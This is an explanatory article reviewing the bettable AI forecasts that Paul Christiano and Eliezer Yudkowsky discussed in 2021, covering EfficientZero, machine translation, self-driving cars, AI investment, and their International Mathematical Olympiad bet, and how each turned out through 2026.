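# Christiano and Yudkowsky's search for bettable AI predictions, and how the predictions turned out

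## The dispute about the pace of AI, and its first test in November 2021

In October and November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two American researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI, looked over chat for near-term events to which they would give different odds. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned for years that AI smarter than people would probably kill everyone. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on getting language models to do what people want, and had left early in 2021 to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. The transcript of their conversation appeared in February 2022.

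Both men expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed about the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano predicted a slow takeoff and proposed as a test that world output would double over some four-year period before it doubled over any one-year period. Even that would be much faster than current growth, since a four-year doubling requires about 19% a year and world output now takes about 25 years to double. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from limited effects to overwhelming power with little large-scale impact in between. Yudkowsky expected something close to that, with ordinary growth of 5% or so a year and then a sudden end.

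Christiano put about 30% on a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and 10–20% on the more extreme world Yudkowsky had in mind.

Both men liked the idea of betting because argument had not settled much, but good bets were hard to find. As the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a world of steady growth looks the same as one that grows steadily until everyone suddenly dies, up to the moment they die. Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about AI and expected to do better than Yudkowsky in practically every category. Yudkowsky thought the future was mostly unpredictable, with rare exceptions, so he could name few events to bet on. He complained that when he did name one, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano's view was about. They eventually agreed on one bet, about the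 International Mathematical Olympiad. Before that, they had an unplanned trial run over a program that played old video games.

### A program that learned Atari games in two hours

On November 3 Yudkowsky shared a new paper, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which presented a program called EfficientZero. The results, if true, seemed to him to be "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the day.

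Their subject was sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learning system needs to reach a given level of performance. Game-playing programs had been very bad at this. AlphaZero, a board-game program from the AI company DeepMind, played 21 million games in training. A human professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

The usual yardstick for doing better was a benchmark called Atari 100k. A program gets 100,000 steps of play in each of 26 Atari games, and then researchers compare its score with that of a human tester who has also had about two hours to get used to the game. They put every game on a common scale:

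(program's score − score of random play) ÷ (human's score − score of random play)

Random play thus earns 0 and the human tester earns 1.

EfficientZero was a modification of MuZero, another DeepMind program. MuZero learns to play a game without being given the rules. It turns each screen image into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and learns to predict the state and reward that will follow each possible action. Before it acts, it uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, spends most of the search on the promising ones, and picks its move from the result. Two hours of play provides little feedback, because MuZero's predictions improve only through rewards, estimates of future reward and the moves selected by the search, and in many games rewards are rare.

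Ye and colleagues made three changes. The most important gave the program more feedback. Shortly after the program predicts the next hidden state, the game shows the actual next screen. EfficientZero encodes that screen and trains its prediction to match, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. The second change dealt with the timing of rewards. In Pong, a player who stands still will obviously miss the ball, but it is hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum of rewards over the next several steps instead of when each one will come. The third change dealt with old games. The program learns partly from games played by a weaker version of itself, whose outcomes are a poor guide to what the current version would achieve. EfficientZero uses fewer steps from the older records and fills in the rest with a fresh search.

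| Program | Frames of play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, as re-run by Ye and colleagues | 400,000 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| SPR, the previous best | 400,000 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| EfficientZero without matching of predicted states | 400,000 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| DQN, DeepMind's early Atari program | 200 million | 2.20 | 0.96 |

No program had beaten the human tester on this benchmark before, by mean or by median. Results varied widely between games, though. EfficientZero outscored the human in 14 of the 26 games. In Breakout it reached about 14 times the human level, and that one game accounts for more than a quarter of the mean. In Private Eye it scored 97 points to the human's 69,571.

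### How large was the jump?

Yudkowsky described the result as learning Atari in 100,000 frames and compared it with MuZero's 200 million, a ratio of 2,000. But the benchmark allows 100,000 steps of four frames each, or 400,000 frames, so the ratio is 500. Even the corrected ratio does not measure the gain, because MuZero with 200 million frames plays far better than EfficientZero does with 400,000. (Ye and colleagues do claim a 500-fold saving, but over DQN.) A score 2.8 times as high does not mean much by itself either. Yudkowsky saw this and asked for the right measure, which is how many frames the previous best method would need to catch up.

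Nobody had measured the gain directly. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows machine learning closely, estimated it from a graph in the paper. At 200,000 frames, the more data-efficient version of MuZero had reached about 50% of human performance and EfficientZero about 190%. If MuZero kept improving at a constant rate, it would need 190 ÷ 50 = 3.8 times as much play to match EfficientZero. Learning curves in Atari tend to flatten, so this probably underestimates the gain, and Christiano himself suspected the true figure was above four. Yudkowsky wrote to the paper's first author, who replied that the team had not made the comparison systematically because long runs cost too much.

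Christiano took the fourfold figure and compared it with the gains of earlier years. He guessed that MuZero was about twice as efficient as the best method of a year before, and that this older method was perhaps four times as efficient as the best of the year before that. Yearly gains of 4x, 2x and 4x do not look like a break in a trend. The record was also easier to beat because it belonged to SPR, which came from a much smaller academic group, and had never belonged to MuZero. SPR predicted future hidden states well but did not plan ahead, while MuZero planned ahead with cruder predictions. Christiano thought that an academic in the field, if asked beforehand, would have predicted a clear win from combining the two. He rightly conceded that Yudkowsky might not trust this judgment, which was made in hindsight and is the weakest part of his case.

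He also described what would have counted against him. If DeepMind had worked hard on this very measure and got nowhere, he would have given a newcomer only a 10–20% chance of making big progress with a similar effort. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who took part in the chat, asked a friend at DeepMind about this. The friend said DeepMind had tried the idea before it was focusing on data efficiency, had found no benefit in that setting, and had then ignored it for a while.

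Meanwhile DeepMind published much the same idea. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, also trained MuZero to predict more than rewards, in three different ways. They tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate new levels endlessly, and Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, rather than on Atari. On Procgen, plain MuZero beat the best earlier methods after 30 million frames, compared with the 200 million those methods had used, and the extra predictions improved it further. These predictions helped much less on robot tasks that were not part of the training. Christiano estimated from the results that the variant closest to EfficientZero was roughly twice as efficient as plain MuZero. Gwern estimated a gain of about fivefold, based on an early point on the curves for the best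 variant. Both estimates are close to the fourfold estimate for Atari and far below 500.

### The conceded point

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, read the exchange and wondered whether Yudkowsky thought a fourfold jump refuted Christiano. Yudkowsky had opened by claiming that Christiano's view was falsified, and he had not withdrawn the claim even after the jump was estimated to be fourfold and a history of similar gains came to light.

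Yudkowsky answered on November 5 that he had at first taken the gain to be one or two orders of magnitude, and should have made clear that Gwern's figure changed things. He wrote that a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view at all. (He counted from MuZero's appearance in 2019, while Christiano had counted one year from the previous record.) He still thought a tenfold gain in the right place could drive the kind of abrupt change he expected. But he thought it likelier that trouble would start when some innovation moved a necessary step from impossible to merely expensive, and that such an innovation might look like a 20% improvement when it came out. This makes his view harder to test, because benchmark numbers would then give little warning.

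On November 26 Christiano claimed credit. The gain had turned out much smaller than Yudkowsky first believed, and DeepMind had a similar result of its own and had apparently not cared much about the measure. If only one of these had been true, Christiano said, he would have moved toward Yudkowsky's view. But he argued that since he would have lost credit for the surprising outcome, it was only fair that he gain credit for the unsurprising one. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him "you win a Bayes point". He partly blamed himself for sharing exciting news too hastily and forgetting that authors present their results in the most exciting way. Even apart from that, he said, his own view had allowed for such a leap, while on Christiano's view it should not have happened, and it mostly had not.

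It was a small point, as Christiano said the next day, because the size of the gain was still unsettled and one event of this kind matters only as part of a larger collection. Neither man had written down a probability beforehand, so nobody can calculate how much the point should count. The episode does show that Yudkowsky mistook an ordinary advance for a revolutionary one, and that other people had to talk him out of it. He conceded that too, and added that he might be making the same mistake when Christiano was not around to check.

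### One jump against many quiet years

Along with the concession, Yudkowsky made an argument about how to keep score. He wrote that even if progress is jerky, it has to look smooth almost all the time. Christiano would then collect small points in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more than that once every year or two. Both men should therefore expect a run of small wins for the steady view for a while, whoever is right.

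The arithmetic supports this. If one forecaster gives an event probability p, another gives it q, and the event happens, the first gains log₂(p/q) bits of evidence on the second. A forecaster who gave twice the probability therefore gains one bit. As an example, with odds that neither man stated, a believer in jumps might give a 10% chance to a big jump on some benchmark in any one year, and a believer in steady progress might give 3%.

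- In a quiet year the believer in steady progress gains log₂(0.97/0.90), about 0.11 bits.
- In a year with a jump the believer in jumps gains log₂(0.10/0.03), about 1.7 bits.

One jump offsets about 16 quiet years. After ten quiet years in a row, the believer in steady progress leads by 1.1 bits, a factor of about two, but a single jump in the eleventh year would put the rival ahead.

By the same numbers, a single benchmark would settle the dispute slowly. If jumps come in 10% of years, the believer in jumps gains on average only about 0.08 bits of evidence a year. If they come in 3% of years, the believer in steady progress gains about 0.05. Reaching odds of ten to one takes 3.3 bits, which is more than 40 years in the first case and about 60 in the second. Twenty unrelated benchmarks would cut that to two or three years. Real benchmarks are related, because one new method often improves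 results on many of them together, but using more of them would still shorten the wait. Betting on many questions at once, as Christiano wanted, was the practical way to get an answer within a few years.

Yudkowsky's argument is sound but limited. A long enough run without jumps, over enough benchmarks, would still count against him, and a jump earns credit only for someone who gave it higher odds in advance. Christiano had pressed this point during the chat. He said that citing isolated events to which he would have given 10% wins little unless the other side gave them higher odds, and so lost credit in all the cases where nothing unusual happened. It isn't clear that a forecaster who says almost anything might happen has accepted those losses.

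### What became of the method

Christiano had said he would be really surprised if EfficientZero turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) work for robots. He was betting against it because larger and better-funded teams were already working on that problem. The original program was also poorly suited to robots, because it could choose only from a short list of actions. To test it on simulated robotics, Ye and colleagues had to divide each range of movement into five settings, and they tried only three simple tasks. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous control, the smooth adjustment of force and position that a robot needs.

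The best-known robot systems of the following years used other methods. Some were large models of images and language, fine-tuned on recordings of people doing the task by remote control. Many walking robots learned in simulators that produce experience so quickly that sample efficiency hardly matters. Christiano's bet looks good on this evidence, though developers could have used a borrowed idea in a robot's training without publicizing it.

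The larger question was which line of research led toward AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Yudkowsky had given the paper weight because he saw MuZero as the central approach of the time and the most AGI-like part of the frontier. Similarly, some commenters on EfficientZero thought the field's attention to language was a distraction that had delayed AGI by years. Christiano replied that learning to predict Atari screens quickly has very little economic relevance, and that he expected anything close to transformative AI to come from a far more crowded field.

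Five years on, language models have won that contest by a wide margin, and the strongest AI systems of late 2026 descend from them. Their developers borrowed from reinforcement learning by taking a model already trained on an enormous amount of text and training it further on rewards. The rewards came at first from human ratings of its answers and later from mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check. The developers mostly left out MuZero's distinctive parts, the learned simulator of its surroundings and the tree search through it. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's kind of search, is a prominent exception. Language models got around the problem that EfficientZero addressed, rather than solving it, by learning from far more text than any person could read.

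So Yudkowsky picked the wrong frontier in November 2021, though two months earlier he had named both MuZero and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as attempts at general ability. Researchers still disagree about whether the change of frontier was itself a jump. Some call it continuous because benchmark scores showed no large break as language models took over. Others find that view baffling. They argue that the two kinds of system work so differently, and raise such different safety problems, that a smooth line of scores does not show how much changed.

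## Forecasts about translation, self-driving cars and AI spending

On November 4, 2021, after arguing about EfficientZero, Christiano and Yudkowsky turned to products people might buy. Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano answered with a median, an outcome he thought reality was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. He warned that he was answering off the top of his head and that his numbers would be easy to beat.

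### How good translation became

For text, Christiano expected real-time translation about as good as that of a bilingual person one standard deviation above average who listens and types the translation as fast as they can.

Nobody ran that exact comparison. The closest is the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which many systems translate the same new texts. The organizers first publish a quick ranking based on automatic metrics, and later one based on human judgments. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) explains that the human ranking is more reliable because automatic metrics can favor systems that produce many candidate translations and keep the one with the best automatic score. In 2024 so many systems entered that the judges could evaluate only 10 to 15 per language pair, according to *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of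 General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024). The judges ranked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, at or near the top for most pairs.

By late 2024, machine translation between widely spoken languages had reached Christiano's median forecast and probably passed it. A language model writes a paragraph in a few seconds, faster than any typist, and a bilingual person typing at full speed has no time to fix mistakes.

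The contest has since become harder. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) chose more complex texts, supplied them as whole documents of several paragraphs, and had professional annotators mark the errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won most often. The conventional translation engines, including Google Translate and DeepL, scored below the language models on every task.

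Yudkowsky did not specify which language the artist spoke, and this matters a lot. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes an attempt to cover 1,600 languages. Human judges scored its translations in 57 directions (one language into another), many of them difficult. On a scale where 4 is really good and 5 is perfect, the strongest earlier system averaged 2.67 and the new one 3.38. The new system did better in 44 of the 57. In many of them, translations went from useless to useful, but an artist who speaks one of these languages would still not have an almost seamless conversation.

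### Voice and video calls

Voice translation also became available, as Christiano thought it probably would, though he expected more delay and a higher cost. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a model interpreting aloud between English and Italian, and that October it opened the technology to developers. A minute of speech in and a minute out cost about $0.30, or $0.002 a word at 150 words a minute. That is nearly a hundred times the price of translating text with a leading model.

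He did not expect standard video calls to include translation, because he thought the user experience would be too much of a pain and "the world sucks". He was proved wrong about captions almost immediately. Google Meet was already testing translated captions when he wrote, and released them generally in January 2022. Zoom followed later that year, and Microsoft Teams had them in its paid Premium version by February 2023.

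Translated speech took longer. Microsoft announced an interpreter for Teams in November 2024 and began previews in 2025. Google brought speech translation to Meet in May 2025, at first only between English and Spanish and only for paying subscribers, and Zoom announced a voice translator in September 2025. If Christiano meant speech, which he had mentioned just before, he was right at the end of 2024 by a few months. But his wording covered translation in general, so the forecast failed.

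### Who led, and what it cost

Christiano called his looser guesses about the translation business a "kind of typical sample", a weaker claim than a median. He imagined that Google would have a reasonably large lead and offer most translation for free, that translation of the quality he described would cost about $0.01 a word, and that revenue would be in the tens of millions of dollars a year.

Google had the most widely used translator in 2024, and it was free to the public. But Google did not have a large lead in quality, since a model from Anthropic won most of that year's contest. Google performed strongly a year later, with Gemini, a general model, rather than with Google Translate.

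A cent a word was far too high a price. Google's translation service for developers charged $20 per million characters, or roughly $0.0001 a word, the same as in 2021. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so this works out at about $0.000024 a word (about 1/400 of a cent), or some 40,000 words per dollar. Christiano partly corrected the price within minutes. When Yudkowsky asked whether they were discussing translation at GPT-3's price, Christiano said he was happy with that and put GPT-3 at about 10,000 words per dollar. In 2024, a dollar bought about four times as many words from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

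The revenue guess was too low. The German company DeepL alone took in well over $100 million in 2024, and investors valued it at $2 billion. Its revenue was still tiny compared with the roughly $60 billion a year that customers spend on translation of all kinds.

Yudkowsky gave no numbers. He believed that GPT-3 must on some level understand what it read, and so should know enough to translate really well, although nobody yet knew how to extract that knowledge. He expected such translation to have huge economic value, even if competition or a free Google product left little profit. He also said that people could fail to notice such an opportunity for arbitrarily long.

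Yudkowsky's technical intuition was right. General models overtook specialized translation engines, mostly as a by-product of learning to do other things with text. But Christiano expected something similar. His "boring" recipe was to train a big language model, add tasks that involve reading one language and writing another, and fine-tune on a smaller amount of high-quality translation. He also allowed for dedicated models for some languages, but these mattered less than he thought they might.

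Yudkowsky was also right that profits would be modest. It is harder to tell whether the value is huge, because free translations barely show up in economic statistics. His remark about people failing to notice made the forecast impossible to disprove, since it would have fitted whether or not good translation existed by 2024. Christiano objected at the time that he couldn't see why Yudkowsky would put the chance of a surprise from outside the established field at something like 50% for transformative AI but under 10% for translation.

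It is unclear whether such a surprise happened, so neither man can claim the result. Google Translate lost to systems whose makers were not mainly working on translation, but these makers were well-funded companies, including Google itself, pushing the most visible method in AI. Christiano had also explicitly allowed that a team of ten competent people might significantly outperform Google Translate, and said he would need to learn the economics before knowing how surprised to be.

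### Tesla and Waymo

Yudkowsky then asked whether Tesla would have solved self-driving by 2024 and be worth $3 trillion instead of $1 trillion, or whether Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, would have beaten it. Christiano gave Tesla a 1/3 chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If it did, he thought its market value would probably exceed $3 trillion, and he gave a 2/3 chance that Waymo would have "at least rolled out to a lot of cities". If Tesla did not, he gave Waymo a 10% chance of having rolled out to about half of big US cities.

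| Outcome in 2024 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla has full self-driving, Waymo is in many cities | 1/3 × 2/3 | 22% |
| Tesla has full self-driving, Waymo is not in many cities | 1/3 × 1/3 | 11% |
| Tesla does not, Waymo is in half of big US cities | 2/3 × 1/10 | 7% |
| Tesla does not, Waymo is not in half of big US cities | 2/3 × 9/10 | 60% |

The last row shows what happened. At the end of 2024, Tesla sold a product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which required a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo ran cars with nobody at the wheel and had opened its service to the general public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Tesla was worth about $1.3 trillion, but the $3 trillion forecast did not apply because its condition was not met.

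This reading assumes that full self-driving means a car that needs no human supervision, though neither man said so. Tesla had been selling a package called Full Self-Driving since 2016. If that counted, the condition would have been true from the start, and Christiano would have been wrong about both the market value and Waymo. He clearly meant more than the product name, but a bet in these words would have led to a dispute over what the term meant.

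The two Waymo figures are also for different targets. "A lot of cities" is an easier target than half of the big ones, so adding 22% and 7% does not give Christiano's overall probability of success for Waymo. Part of the drop from 2/3 to 10% comes from the harder target, so the drop does not show how closely he thought the two companies' success was linked.

Putting 60% on the right outcome out of four is respectable, but it is little evidence about the dispute because Yudkowsky gave no odds of his own and said he didn't know whether his questions made sense.

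Events since then have moved toward the outcome to which Christiano gave a 7% chance. By early 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers in about ten metropolitan areas. These included five of the ten most populous US cities (Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio and Dallas), although in some of them it served only selected riders in part of the city. On a generous reading, Waymo reached half of big US cities a little over a year late. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began removing the employee from some cars. Tesla owners still had to supervise their cars' self-driving.

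### The crowded field

Christiano made the translation and car forecasts casually and said he was more confident about other claims. Yudkowsky had asked whether Christiano's view depended on powerful AI coming from mainstream research rather than an obscure area, and Christiano agreed that it more or less did. He ranked several fields from least to most crowded: EfficientZero, language modeling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modeling in 2021, and computer vision in 2021. He said anything close to transformative AI would be "way way off the right end" of that range. His view did not require it to be the most profitable way of doing anything at the time, but he expected speculative investment in it to be far larger than investment in language models was in 2021.

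He also said that language modeling in 2021 was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors. World chip sales that year were about $556 billion, so if he was thinking of money, language modeling was between about $56 million and $560 million.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent around $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and at the start of 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Not all of this is for AI, and buying data centers is not the same as doing research. But even a tenth of it would be at least a hundred times Christiano's implied figure for 2021. Fully transformative AI has not arrived, so his claim could still fail if some neglected method produces it first. So far, this is his most successful forecast from the conversation.

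ChatGPT only partly fits what Christiano said would seriously challenge his view, which was big applications achieved by clever insights in uncrowded areas. A skeptic could count it against him because language modeling was small by his own estimate, and a year later it produced one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. But OpenAI built ChatGPT by enlarging a familiar kind of model and training it on human ratings, a method Christiano had helped develop, and Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in the company. The product surprised the public much more than the technique surprised researchers. Christiano's examples of where the money might come from, which included self-driving and industrial robotics, were less successful, since chat assistants and programming tools have earned AI developers much more.

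Christiano made a related forecast about the cost of training AI models. In the comments on his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky listed outcomes he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. The list included rapid growth of the world economy, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and he did not expect a $10 trillion model until after people had already faced the danger from AI. He proposed less extreme versions, and assumed he gave much higher odds than Yudkowsky to a $1 billion training run.

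Developers rarely publish their costs, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in mid-2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. Christiano was evidently right to take billion-dollar training runs seriously. It is impossible to know how much credit he gained over Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky never stated his odds and Christiano was guessing at them.

### Does revenue count against a fast takeoff?

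In 2023 Christiano tried to use the AI industry's growth to distinguish his view from fast takeoff. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. He suggested that a believer in fast takeoff would expect less, anywhere from $10 million, roughly what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion. He spread the probability evenly across the six powers of ten in that range.

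Each tenfold rise in revenue then rules out another sixth of the fast-takeoff view's original probability, while the slow-takeoff view loses none because it predicted the rise. Christiano guessed that revenue from large general models would be about $1 billion in 2023. Reaching that level took two of the six steps and left 2/3 of the fast-takeoff probability, so the odds should have shifted toward slow takeoff by a factor of 1 ÷ 2/3 = 1.5. At $100 billion the factor would be 3.

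He also thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion in two to three years, if not sooner. OpenAI alone was earning at that rate by June 2025. In 2026, AI companies' revenue reached about 0.4% of US output, or a little over $100 billion a year. By Christiano's method, that is about 1.6 bits of evidence for slow takeoff.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, rejected the method. He leaned toward fast takeoff but did not count language models as early forms of AGI, so his view implied nothing about their sales. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. It would be absurd to claim that the law spreads probability evenly over half-lives from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to lower its score when physicists measure the real value.

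Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed can't be so separate from what other AI does. In his view, if systems that fall short of AGI transform the world first, then takeoff was slow, whatever those systems are called. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect the impact of these systems to stop growing at some point, or expect AGI to arrive before that impact becomes large. He asked Byrnes where the impact would plateau and, if the answer was between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, why it would plateau there.

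Byrnes answered that the early steps had never been in doubt. Tourists were using a bad online translator in the 1990s, and translation alone was a $60 billion industry, so any reasonable person would have expected ordinary AI to earn more than $1 billion a year eventually. The controversial part of Christiano's view, he argued, was that it would earn $100 trillion, and reaching $1 billion was little evidence about that. Christiano accepted that slow takeoff, as he usually defined it, could remain possible until AI reached about $100 trillion a year.

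Both have a point, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the range chosen. If Christiano's range starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, it covers four powers of ten, and revenue of $100 billion has already passed two of them, so the factor falls from 3 to 2. If a believer in fast takeoff puts nearly all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, today's revenue is almost no evidence, but growth over the next few years could be very strong evidence. Christiano was right that believers in fast takeoff have to put their probability somewhere, but he had a weaker case for choosing the range on their behalf.

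### Later verdicts

In 2025, readers on the forum LessWrong revisited the 2021 discussions. One gave Christiano a mild advantage for predicting more investment, revenue and impact before AGI, and smoother progress in programming, but found the comparison difficult because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

In *I enjoyed most of IABED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, reviewed a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. He questioned the idea that superhuman AI would arrive in a world much like today's. Another reader replied that this idea had become more plausible since 2021. The reader argued that AI could now do remarkable things, including mathematics at the level of the best school students, but its economic effects were limited, and that investment was growing very fast, but mostly on speculation. People in 2021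 would have found that combination strange, according to the reader, who thought it should surprise Christiano and Shlegeris more than Yudkowsky and Soares.

Christiano had explicitly predicted speculative investment, so the point about speculation is weaker than it looks. The gap between AI's ability and its economic effect is a more serious problem for him. If AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful while its revenue is still around $1 trillion a year, he will have been right about investors crowding in but wrong about how much the world would change first. Another participant in the forum's discussions thought something like this was likely, expecting revenue to pass $1 trillion before AI could easily take over the world but doubting that it would pass the $10 trillion Christiano seemed to have in mind. Measured in powers of ten, that would still be closer to Christiano's expectation than to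 Yudkowsky's.

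## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

For most of the questions they discussed, only Christiano gave odds. The exception was a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, and each full solution earns seven points. About one in twelve wins gold.

In November 2021 Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if AI systems started proving hard theorems in 2023 and one of them won IMO gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%. In a comment thread that month, a reader pointed out that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied by doubling their number to "at least 16%".

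Christiano started at 4% for the same period. He had competed at the IMO in 2008, and he went through the papers from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on each. Four of the ten looked out of reach, four looked tough but possible, and two (2011 and 2015) looked feasible. He had underestimated how often four full solutions are enough for gold, so a machine might win gold if the paper happened to suit it. He therefore raised his probability of gold to 8% and applied his original 4% to a harder target, solving the "hardest problem" on the paper.

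He chose that problem by a fixed rule. It is problem 6 unless problem 6 is geometry, or problem 6 is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics, in which case it is problem 3. Combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging things, tend to each need a new idea, while a program can solve much of geometry and algebra by routine calculation.

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a program that had proved some contest problems, two of them from the IMO. Christiano responded with the terms of a bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest took gold, within the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had earlier predicted, more loosely, that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, so a system finished that autumn and tested on the July paper might have counted under his wording but not under Christiano's.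 The actual result satisfied both.

### What the bet was worth

Yudkowsky's figure became a flat 16%, which gives these scores:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of evidence on Christiano.
- If no AI does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about 1/8.

The bet was never going to settle much. If the true probability of gold was 16%, Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If it was 8%, Christiano's was about 0.04 bits. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability and earn more credit if an AI won gold, but Yudkowsky kept his at 16%.

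One commenter thought that even a full bit of evidence was too much, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter said a win for Yudkowsky should raise the weight people gave his views by perhaps 5%, rather than double it. Christiano mostly agreed and moved his sentence about doubling to a footnote.

Yudkowsky's 16% was also not especially bold compared with other estimates in the comments. One reader posted 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than Yudkowsky. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, an early trader found the chance at 58% and bet it down to 40%. Christiano said he was somewhat uneasy about this, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the contrarian position. By the same scoring, the reader who posted 30% finished 0.9 bits ahead of Yudkowsky, nearly as far as Yudkowsky finished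 ahead of Christiano.

### The updates Christiano announced in advance

Before any AI had won a gold medal, Christiano wrote down how one would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would also raise his probability of a hard, or fast, takeoff from 30% to 50%, because gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI more than the slow, smooth growth of models does. Finally, he would move toward Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

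An AI winning gold would have raised Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That multiplies the odds by 2.3, so his figures imply that gold was 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. Combined with his overall 8% chance of gold, this gives about 13% in a hard-takeoff world and 6% otherwise. His estimate for the world Yudkowsky expected was therefore already close to Yudkowsky's 16%. If no AI won gold, Christiano's 30% should have fallen only to about 28%.

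He also said the bet would reveal little about deep facts of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods of theorem proving. In his view, it couldn't test trend extrapolation, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. Theorem proving had attracted little money, so he thought the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in a crowded field, or about his forecast of heavy investment in economically important areas.

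This list is hard to reconcile with the announced updates. Much of Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement was about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. If the bet provided little evidence about this, a change of 20 percentage points in the probability of a hard takeoff looks too large.

### The contests of 2024 and 2025

No AI came near gold in 2022 or 2023. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialized systems had together solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. The score was one point short of gold, but even a gold score would not have counted for the bet. The software developer Simon Willison noted a year later, quoting DeepMind, that people had first translated the problems into formal language by hand and that the systems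 had taken up to three days to solve some of them.

| | DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Needed for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | Translated by hand | Official text | Official text |
| Time | Up to three days | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Graders | Mathematicians DeepMind engaged | Three former IMO medalists | IMO coordinators |
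| Unsolved | 3 and 5 | 6 | 6 |

Both 2025 systems were language models that wrote their proofs in words rather than formal code. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes an experimental model that had no tools or internet access. Google gave its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about IMO questions.

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organization "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing the companies used and whether people had helped. That is a fair caution for anyone comparing the models with students, but it did not affect the bet, because Christiano had already said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

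The result surprised people close to the work. Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that IMO gold in 2025 had seemed really unlikely when a colleague asked about it in Wei's first week at the company. The Manifold market was at around 40% before the announcement, down from about 85%.

### The hardest problem

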